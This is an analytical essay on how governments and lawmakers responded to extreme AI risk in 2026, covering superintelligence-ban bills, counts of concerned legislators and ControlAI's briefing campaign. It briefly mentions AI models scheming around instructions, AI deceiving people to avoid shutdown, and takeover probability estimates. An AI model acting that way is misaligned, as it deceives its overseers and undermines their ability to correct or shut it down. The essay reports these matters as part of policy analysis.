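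Some lawmakers were unmoved. A senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Moran supported a kill switch but called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" because "we need AI to flourish."

On 12 September Amodei published his essay asking the industry to slow down. Trump replied two days later that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." WLRN reports that he also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax." House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the country would lose the race to China if Congress rushed into an emergency session.

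Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing on advanced AI for all senators. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill. Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a private briefing with experts for his colleagues, and Geoffrey Hinton also briefed lawmakers. But the House had only four working days left before the election campaign, and lawmakers went home without passing any law to regulate AI.

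Lawmakers' own investments may partly explain why Congress has not passed a law. Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* reports that an investigation by the news site Sludge found at least 105 members of Congress, about one in five, whose households had invested in AI or the industries supplying it. These investments were worth between $75 million and $287 million in total. Yet some heavily invested members supported stronger rules, and much of the money was in large companies that ordinary investors also hold, such as Meta and Alphabet. The short calendar and opposition from the Speaker and the president explain the lack of a law at least as well.

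### A bill, a dialogue and an accord

Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Three weeks later, on 23 September, he introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate (S. 5493). Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day. Both bills would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

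According to The Standard, the House bill would ban anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, generally meaning any system trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, until the new department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train or modify such a system, or deploy one that was not already public. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

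The threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the one in Biden's order, which only required companies to report what they were doing. AP's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, but that it is unlikely to pass. Both versions went to committee, and neither had become law by December. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that Britain had its own bill to ban superintelligence.

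After Trump and Xi met, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune, so the two governments may not have had the same danger in mind. The reporting channel is still useful and could ease the distrust between rivals that Guest describes, but it does not limit what either country may build.

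On 29 September, two weeks after calling the takeover claim a hoax, Trump signed an accord on superintelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to have both internal and outside auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump encouraged the industry to police itself, though AP notes that it left room for future regulation. He seems to have responded to the public alarm without sharing it. A government can do a good deal in response to public alarm, but it can also stop when the public loses interest.

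### The November elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. The exit poll combined two issues in one question, so someone worried about electricity bills or a nearby data centre would have counted towards the 56%. An AP-NORC poll in September asked about AI itself and found that 64% of Americans thought it was developing too fast, although people can think this without worrying about extinction.

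*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. This is enough to set the agenda but not to make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even a united party would need four Republican senators. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House if everyone voted.

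More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. But Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act to make companies disclose how they use AI to build better AI, and she might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a special House committee on AI to keep the subject for their own committees. A scandal over Nvidia and the sale of advanced chips to China also took up much of Congress's attention in November and led to a push for stricter export controls rather than safety rules.

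In early December Sanders said the government should treat AI development as a national emergency. Lawmakers were circulating bills on independent testing, mandatory incident reports and kill switches. AP found no clear agreement on which of these ideas a final law should contain, or on whether it should override state laws.

### How many lawmakers are worried?

Segerie reports that by mid-2026, 40 current members of Congress, about 7% of the total, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. In a Q&A published a week later, he put the number at 39 (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats). He writes that the number had grown from "a handful" in early 2023 and was doubling roughly every five and a half months.

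The original count seems to come from a tracker kept by Beall's organisation, the AI Policy Network. Beall was also the witness Tokuda questioned at the 2025 hearing. A group that briefs lawmakers is well placed to know what they think, but it also has an interest in showing that a growing number are worried.

The rate of growth cannot be right for the whole period. Early 2023 to mid-2026 is about 40 months, and a number that doubles every 5.5 months grows about 150-fold in that time:

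2^(40 / 5.5) ≈ 150.

At that rate, five such members in early 2023 would have become about 750 by mid-2026, but Congress has only 535 members. Growth from five to 40 is only three doublings, or about one every 13 months. The faster rate could be correct for a shorter recent period, for example if Congress still had only about five such members in early 2025.

The count also includes people who discuss AGI without fearing loss of control of it. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, published in January 2026, Zephaniah Roe had Anthropic's Claude search for every member's public statements on AI and an OpenAI model score them. He found roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously, and no substantial statements about AI from 151 others. He lists 21 names and describes seven as showing little or no concern about safety. Most of these seven worried about losing the AI race to China. Roe checked many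 of the quotations and found very few mistakes, but he admits that the scores are noisy. A reader who works in politics warned him that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill to address it.

A newer count is much higher. In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) found that 162 members of the incoming Congress, or about 30%, had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously (42 senators and 120 House members). Amram also used Claude to grade the statements, then checked nearly all the senators himself but was less thorough with the House. The increase from 40 to 162 in a few months is partly real, since dozens of lawmakers spoke up for the first time in September, but it also reflects newly elected members and a different question. A lawmaker who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a virus may take catastrophic risk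 seriously without ever having mentioned AGI or loss of control.

Attitudes to AI in general divide more along party lines. NOTUS examined statements and bills from 256 members in June 2026 and found that nearly 70% of Republicans were broadly positive about AI, while nearly 60% of Democrats were broadly critical. The 39 members in Segerie's count, by contrast, came from the two parties in almost equal numbers. A Democrat may want strict rules for data centres without ever having thought about superintelligence, and a Republican who dislikes regulation may still be frightened of it. NOTUS's reporter asked members to confirm how she had classified them, and she moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" after their staff objected, so even this simpler measure depended on how members wanted to appear.

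### What people told the United Nations

Segerie and his colleagues also searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. They counted how many contained certain words:

| Term | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| terms for biological risk | 32 | 2% |
| "superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "takeover" | 1 | under 0.1% |

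The method misses anyone who describes the danger in other words. The reader who later searched the same submissions with an AI model found loss of control or similar concerns in 108 of them (7%). The African Union, for example, warned that AI might deceive people to avoid being shut down. Segerie replied that loss of control is not the same as extinction. He went through 64 submissions that his own software had flagged as discussing AI with goals of its own, and judged that only about nine described a danger to humanity's existence.

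Both figures are reasonable, but they measure different things. The 7% is more useful for judging who has noticed the problem, because an official can worry about losing control of AI without using the word "takeover". Neither figure measures what governments think, since many of the submissions came from campaign groups, companies and research institutes. People who write to the UN about AI are also likely to be more interested in it than most officials, so if only 7% of them mention loss of control, the share among officials who work on other subjects is probably lower.

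Governments were also slow to name loss of control as a danger in negotiations with one another. Segerie writes that the main AI risk discussed at the most recent meeting of the G7, a group of rich democracies, was harm to children. The ministers' declaration mentioned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not loss of control.

### Where each government stands

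Segerie designed his scale for individuals, and every government contains people at several levels. The table roughly places each government's leadership, based on what its leaders have said and done in public. "Below 0" means that most of those leaders had probably never heard a serious case that AI poses extreme risks.

| Government | 2016 | End of 2023 | Early 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
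| White House | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0, with some officials at 2 |
| US Congress | below 0 | mostly 0 or below | mostly 0 or below | 0 to 1, with a few at 2 or 3 |
| United Kingdom | 0 or below | 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| European Union | 0 or below | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| China | unknown | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The White House is the clearest case of awareness rising and then falling. In 2026, Trump had heard of the danger and rejected it, which put him at the same level as Obama ten years earlier, although Trump had far more evidence. His officials still tested models for dangerous abilities. Segerie counts about three members of Congress at Level 3, including Hawley, Blumenthal and probably Sanders.

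British governments of both main parties have funded a large testing institute, which keeps the country near Level 2. But the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, and two years later it had not passed any. The EU has the strongest law. China is the hardest to place, because its officials rarely disagree in public and an official document that mentions loss of control may reflect the beliefs of only a few specialists.

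### Awareness without much law

The EU's AI Act was the only law from these four governments that made developers of the most powerful models manage extreme risks. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers under these rules. Segerie doubts that the Commission will use this power much, because it has been slow to punish companies under an earlier law on social media.

Congress had passed several laws that touch on AI, including a ban on publishing intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent and rules on how the armed forces assess AI systems. None of them limited or supervised the development of the most capable models. Rep. Lieu complained, in an interview his office published, that he couldn't name a single law with guardrails on AI that the House Republican leadership had passed that term. His complaint is a little unfair, since the House passed the ban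 on intimate images 409 to 2, but it is accurate about extreme risk.

American states did more. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. After the alarm of September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up the state's rules on independent oversight. New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027.

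Governments can also act without a new law. In June 2026, American officials took three days to order Mythos and Fable 5 offline. That is a very short L, but the order responded to one supposed flaw in models that already existed. It gave the government no lasting way to prevent a company from training a more dangerous model.

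## Does briefing lawmakers change what they believe and do?

ControlAI's campaign in Britain is the best-documented attempt to tell lawmakers about superintelligence face to face. The nonprofit wants governments to ban superintelligence because it believes nobody can build it safely. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, described her first meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) and wrote a second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, in early 2026. Her team started in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament.

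### How the campaign works

ControlAI tries to take each lawmaker through five steps:

1. Staff write to lawmakers they have never met. García Martínez first looked for people with an interest in AI, but this was slow, and writing to others worked better than she expected. She keeps following up until somebody answers, and asks everyone she meets to suggest a colleague.
2. Usually two staff members give a 45-minute briefing.
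3. They ask the lawmaker to sign a statement.
4. They encourage people who have signed to speak publicly about the danger.
5. They help supporters with questions, debates, amendments and bills.

The briefing starts with the 2023 statement on extinction and the list of people who signed it. García Martínez found that if she just said AI could cause extinction, lawmakers would ask her to prove it, and she lacked the authority to do so. They took the claim more seriously when they saw Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the AI companies on the list. When people object that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors, she answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

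She then explains that developers train AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so they do not fully understand what they have made. She describes experiments by the AI testing organisation Apollo Research in which models schemed to get around their instructions. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them.

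The statement that lawmakers sign says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called preventing extinction from AI a global priority. It also says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", while specialised AI brings benefits, and it asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. Parliamentary staff warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 lawmakers had done so by February 2026.

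### Who came, what they knew and how many signed

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez held more than 150 meetings, 140 of them introductory briefings. Parliamentarians attended 126 of the briefings, and only their staff attended the other 14. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

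In her first account, García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that was too dangerous. Others thought a machine would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none.

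These are her impressions from conversations, and she did not test anyone's knowledge. They do support Alfour's view that many lawmakers have never heard the argument. But the campaign also attracted people who knew a good deal about AI, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, whom ControlAI lists as a supporter.

By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had signed. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reported that this had risen to about one in two by January 2026. García Martínez says that the first ten signatures were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50 the campaign began to spread on its own as supporters introduced their colleagues. She also credits the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress.

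By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. In an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author report that 48.5% of the lawmakers who had a meeting signed afterwards, excluding existing supporters. If all of the roughly 160 meetings had been with people who had not yet signed, that rate would give about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so supporters must have signed in another way, for example by email or before their meeting. lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to the thousands of emails that members of the public sent through ControlAI's website.

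### What became of the debates, the amendment and the bill

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, one about an international moratorium. Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a debate on 8 January by asking what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, which is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). He asked ministers to recognise that superintelligence threatens extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to promote an international ban.

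Fairfax did not need a briefing to convince him. He said he had spoken about the subject two years earlier and in his twenties, after reading a book about it. His question quoted a recent warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about AI systems that might escape human control. ControlAI seems to have helped an already worried peer make his case, which is useful but different from changing his mind. The government did not take up Fairfax's call for a ban.

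On 18 March a group of MPs from several parties proposed an amendment, NC12, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, drafted it with the group's help, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. The minister would also have had to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence.

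The Commons had not considered NC12 by May, and the bill evidently went to the Lords without it, because peers then proposed much the same powers. Kelly (2026) reported on their proposal in early September in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the Cabinet Office said that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from building or misusing AI elsewhere. A software executive argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that the incidents of 2026 came from badly configured systems and that a shutdown power would not have prevented them. But Sobel's amendment was a last resort for emergencies, so it could be useful without preventing every ordinary mistake.

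On 8 September, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI wrote. The bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate artificial superintelligence in Britain, restrict "precursors" that could help somebody build it, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. It defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible. A developer might not know that a system fits this definition until it is too late, which is presumably why the bill covers precursors.

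Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Parliament scheduled the next debate on the bill for 13 November. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

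The government did propose measures of its own. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that his announcement contained no timetable and no duties for AI developers (IT Pro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). On 19 October, the government proposed an amendment that would help it investigate how AI-related cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes an October clause, probably the same amendment, that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

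These proposals and Sobel's bill came after the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents involving Anthropic's models. Sobel introduced his bill on the day Jacob Coxon's resignation alarmed Congress. ControlAI had a draft and a list of sympathetic MPs ready, but nobody can tell how many of the 70 signatories would have signed the letter in a quieter month.

In Canada, one ControlAI employee, Samuel Buteau, met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. A cross-party group of MPs signed a statement, and Parliament held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included Miotti, Buteau, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Most of the witnesses Miotti names came from organisations already campaigning about the danger. Miotti does not claim that the hearings changed Canadian law, and neither does lgonza in their evaluation.

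### What the signatures can and cannot prove

Almost all of these figures come from ControlAI. Outsiders can check the names of its supporters and what they say in Parliament, but not how many people it approached or what those people believed beforehand. García Martínez judges a briefing by what parliamentarians do afterwards, because they are polite and will not tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time.

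People who accept a briefing also differ from those who do not. Lgonza's evaluation gives 125 supporters as 8.9% of all British parliamentarians, which implies about 1,400 in total. The 126 briefings with parliamentarians therefore reached about one in eleven. The others may have been busy, uninterested or hostile, and there is no reason to expect half of them to sign if briefed.

ControlAI could have measured its effect by inviting lawmakers in random order. Let *E* be the share of the group invited early that speaks publicly about superintelligence within a year, *L* the share of the group that has not yet had an invitation, and *a* the share of the early group that accepts. If an invitation affects only people who accept it, then

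effect of attending = (E − L) / a.

Suppose that 9% accept the invitation, and that 5% of the early group and 2% of the other group speak out. The briefing would then have led about a third of those who attended to speak out. This comparison includes everyone who received an invitation, so it would not matter that keener people accept more often. But if early supporters recruited colleagues from the other group, the experiment would underestimate the campaign's effect.

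Signing also takes fairly little commitment. A Labour MP could sign mainly to remind the government of its own promise, and anyone can agree that famous scientists have warned about extinction without personally expecting it. On Segerie's four-level scale, a signature proves that someone has reached Level 0 and suggests Level 1. The first people to sign probably took more of a risk, since they had no colleagues to point to. About 46 MPs had signed by May 2026, and at most 11 of them, about a quarter, had also backed an actual change in the law by co-sponsoring NC12. The September letter is stronger evidence because it asked for a ban that the government opposed.

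### Comparing ControlAI with other campaigns

Lgonza and a co-author wanted to know whether 125 supporters in 16 months was impressive. They chose eight other British campaigns, all fairly successful, and compared how many politicians each recruited, how long it took, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on their draft. Their evaluation is therefore not independent, though they disclose these ties and invite criticism.

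They conclude that ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest rate, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. The table uses their figures for ControlAI and three of the other campaigns. The last two columns are ratios of those figures.

| Campaign | Politicians recruited | Time | Per month | Per parliamentary staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | 31 |
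| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5½ years | 3.7 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3½ years | 9.8 | 6–12 |

ControlAI does well on these numbers but does not stand out. Zero Hour recruited about as many people for each member of staff. The People's Pledge, which counted only MPs, recruited them at well over twice ControlAI's rate. The evaluation also counts from December 2024, although García Martínez began briefing in September. Counting from September lowers ControlAI's rate to about 6.3 a month.

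ControlAI had a harder subject than the People's Pledge. Polls showed 61% of the public in favour of an EU referendum before the Pledge began, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. When ControlAI started, the evaluators knew of only one serving legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, the American congressman Ted Lieu. Getting 125 politicians to support an unfamiliar and slightly embarrassing cause is an achievement for about three parliamentary staff.

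The evaluators' evidence is not enough to support their further claim that funding ControlAI is one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. They measured how many signatures a donation buys, but its value also depends on how much those signatures raise the chance of a good law and how much the law reduces the risk, which they did not measure.

The Big Ask campaign shows that signatures can lead to a law. Friends of the Earth started it in May 2005, the government included a climate bill in its programme 18 months later, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. But about 200,000 people also wrote to their MPs and more than 100 organisations took part, in a country that already largely accepted that climate change was a problem. Support among MPs can also shrink. The Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 MPs, but had 49 after the 2024 election.

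### How much can one conversation do?

Research on voters is a reason to doubt that a single briefing changes many minds. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie cites the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who studied deep canvassing, in which a canvasser has a long, personal conversation with someone at their door. Ten minutes of this moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of public opinion to about the 53rd percentile. Segerie calls deep canvassing the gold standard of persuasion, and notes that ordinary brief contact from campaigns has almost no effect on how people vote.

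Suppose a briefing had the same effect, lawmakers' sympathy follows a bell curve, and they sign once their sympathy passes a certain level. If 48.5% signed after a briefing, about 45% would have signed without one if asked. On these assumptions, ControlAI gained far more support by finding sympathetic lawmakers and asking them to sign than by changing their minds. That would still be useful, because sympathetic lawmakers who do not know about one another cannot act together.

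The comparison with canvassing may be too pessimistic. Canvassers usually talk about subjects voters already have opinions on, while many of García Martínez's listeners had never considered superintelligence. Her meetings also lasted more than four times as long. But a new opinion may fade quickly if nobody mentions the subject again.

Segerie thinks a half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff achieves "almost nothing" by itself, so advocates have to return, and officials need to hear the same message from several independent people. García Martínez's figures imply that just over ten of her roughly 150 meetings were follow-ups. But her supporters may have repeated the message to their colleagues.

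### Industry has far more meetings

AI companies can repeat their message much more often. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, according to figures Segerie cites from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had 10.

Lgonza's evaluation found a similar imbalance in Britain. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, official records show that ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department then responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. Some parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

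Ministers have good reasons to meet AI companies, such as discussing data centres or computer security, and the companies do not all want the same rules, so the number of meetings doesn't show how much influence the companies had. But it does suggest a weakness in ControlAI's position, because the group mostly briefed backbench MPs and peers, who can propose a ban, while companies mostly met ministers, who can decide whether the proposal goes any further.

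### Should people move from research to advocacy?

Segerie wants people in AI governance to spend less time on research and more on persuasion. He argues that the field already knows of many useful safety measures that companies do not apply. He cites SaferAI's ratings of how well AI companies manage risk. The highest score was 35%, for Anthropic, but a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 59%. He also cites an estimate that American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for each advocate, and thinks the ratio should be one to one, or even three advocates for each researcher. The estimate comes from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Segerie and García Martínez are advocates too.

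Whether there are too few advocates depends on how much one more advocate would achieve compared with one more researcher, which the ratio alone cannot show. Three people can brief a large part of a parliament, while a difficult technical question may need dozens. ControlAI's results suggest that an adviser in a country that has none would reach many lawmakers who have never heard the argument. The results are weaker evidence of what a tenth adviser in Westminster would add.

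To show how much political will could achieve, Segerie cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI under control. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as it is, and about 19% under a strong international agreement to slow down. His earlier estimate for the second case was 7%. The increase slightly supports Segerie's critics, because it implies that even determined governments would need much better technical solutions.

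One commenter on Segerie's essay doubted that existing safety practices are good enough to build a campaign around. Segerie replied that he does not expect them to control a superintelligence, but that tests and incident reports would show when current methods start to fail. Another commenter worried that future systems might keep learning after release, which could make today's tests useless. If so, advocates could win a law that requires the wrong tests. This is a good reason to ask for rules that regulators can update, and to continue the research needed to update them.

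A related objection is that researchers who become known as campaigners may lose access to officials who value neutral advice. Segerie admits this worries him, since governments invite his think tank partly because it seems serious and technical. He suggests that some organisations campaign from outside while others advise from inside. Briefings also depend on research. García Martínez uses Apollo's experiments, and Segerie presents a study of misbehaving models at all his meetings.

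A policy advocate who replied to Segerie described an experiment on which arguments work, run by Social Change Lab, which studies campaigning. It involved about 3,500 people and eleven possible harms from AI. Extinction resonated least, and reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction itself. People tend to mention job losses first, but these were among the least effective harms at getting them to act. ControlAI succeeded with lawmakers using the word "extinction", but those lawmakers also met an adviser in person and saw a list of eminent names, and ControlAI never tried a different message on a similar group, so its success does not contradict the experiment.

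One objection to early advocacy is that political will is going to rise anyway, so people should prepare by working out how countries could check on each other's AI projects. Segerie answers that it probably won't rise fast enough, and that a crisis leads to good laws only if somebody has already done the groundwork. Events in Britain in 2026 partly support him. When AI agents began attacking real companies, MPs and peers had already drafted shutdown powers and a ban, but ministers rejected both and wrote a narrower measure of their own.

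## Can early warnings make the danger worse?

A warning that persuades nobody wastes little more than the advocate's time. Other warnings could do real harm by encouraging a race to build advanced AI, turning AI safety into one party's cause, making the people who gave them look foolish, or leading to bad laws.

Under the timing condition, N + L ≤ W, a campaign that persuades governments to act could still leave things worse. Suppose that early advocacy makes governments act *b* years sooner, but also brings the last useful date forward by *r* years by prompting somebody to build dangerous AI faster. The shortfall then changes by *r* − *b*, so the advocacy helps only if *b* is larger than *r*. For example, if governments act two years sooner but the last useful date comes three years sooner, the shortfall grows by one year.

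### Warnings and races

Anyone who warns that AI could take over the world is also claiming that it could be extraordinarily powerful. Most listeners may decide that nobody should build it, but a few may decide to build it first. If five governments could each build advanced AI, and each had an independent 10% chance of deciding to build it first, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Szilard and Ellsberg both helped speed up races against rivals who were doing much less than the two men feared.

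China's AI plan of July 2017 is a good test of this argument. In it, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Prominent people had been warning about superintelligence since 2014, and Musk had discussed the danger at a conference in China in 2015, so a warning could have prompted the plan.

The evidence points to a Go match instead. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, widely considered the greatest Go player of the previous decade. Many of China's leading computer scientists went to watch, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised on the plan called the defeat a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and that officials immediately began to reconsider their AI strategy. Baidu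 searches for "artificial intelligence" peaked for the year just after the match. The following month, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what the match meant for command and decision-making. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, in May 2017, and the plan came out two months later.

China's push into AI had other causes besides AlphaGo. Ding writes that the Chinese military began to invest more in AI after the Pentagon announced a new technology strategy in 2014, and that a 2016 plan for emerging industries already ranked AI sixth among 69 national tasks. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, cited China's social needs to argue for a new stage of AI development. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, emphasise domestic problems such as the cost of healthcare for an ageing population. They also think the science ministry,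 which was losing influence, hoped AI would keep it relevant.

American policy papers mattered too. In Metz's *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent* (2018), Elsa Kania, who helped translate the Chinese plan, says the US plans of 2016 were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy. Foreign Policy's *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), an opinion article, had already made a similar claim in its title. One of those American reports briefly described an intelligence explosion, so Chinese planners may well have read a warning about extreme risk, but they seem to have borrowed the reports' ambition instead. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and "a new engine of economic development". In its paragraph on risk, it mentions jobs, law, privacy and international relations,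 and asks for AI that is safe and controllable. Creemers and colleagues considered this attention to governance "uncommonly foresighted", but it does not suggest that fear of superintelligence led to the plan.

Some people in China responded to Western warnings by calling for restraint. Ding describes a 2017 book from the research institute of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. The book discusses the Asilomar AI Principles, which AI researchers and safety advocates had agreed on in California that January, and calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. Other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such talk.

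China's plan is therefore poor evidence that warnings start races between states, because AlphaGo's display of ability and a rival's spending plans explain it much better. Warnings are still indirectly connected to the plan, since people worried about AI had helped DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, find its first major investor. According to the South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, people then began calling the plan a new Sputnik moment for Washington. The article itself argues that Beijing must compete to win, even at the risk of unleashing something it cannot control. This shows that a person can accept the warning and still favour a race, though one newspaper article is not government policy.

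The case against early warnings is stronger for companies. Fear of what Google might do with AI helped create OpenAI, distrust of OpenAI's leaders led to Anthropic, and competition between the two hurried ChatGPT's release. The best reply is that somebody else would have built similar systems. Google and Baidu were already bidding millions of dollars for Hinton's team in 2012, and neither needed a warning to see the value of AI. The worried founders therefore probably did not bring advanced AI forward by decades, but they could easily have done so by a year or two.

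The same warnings also led to much of the research on how to control AI. Powerful AI built two years later by people who had never thought about the danger might have been worse. Nobody can measure either effect well enough to know which is larger.

Governments would learn much less about AI's power from a new warning in 2026 than they would have in 2014, because they can already see it in existing systems. A minister who has read about Mythos knows that AI can be used as a weapon. But governments could still put far more money into AI than they have, so advocates cannot assume that all the harm from a race has already happened.

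### When one party adopts the cause

People worried about AI risk had their greatest success in Washington under Joe Biden, and some of them later wondered whether that success had turned Republicans against them. The timing fits, since Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023 and Donald Trump promised at a rally in Iowa that December to cancel it. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the Republican Party put the promise in its platform the following July.

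Trump's stated objections to Biden's order had little to do with extreme risk. In Iowa he linked it to censorship. In July 2025 he signed an order requiring companies that sell AI to the government to remove "ideological agendas" from their models, and complained of "woke Marxist lunacy", according to Michigan Public (2025). Biden had put his rules for dangerous models in the same order as measures against discrimination, so a politician who disliked one part had a reason to reject all of it. Trump might have revoked it anyway, since he also opposed restrictions on innovation and had promised to undo much of what Biden did.

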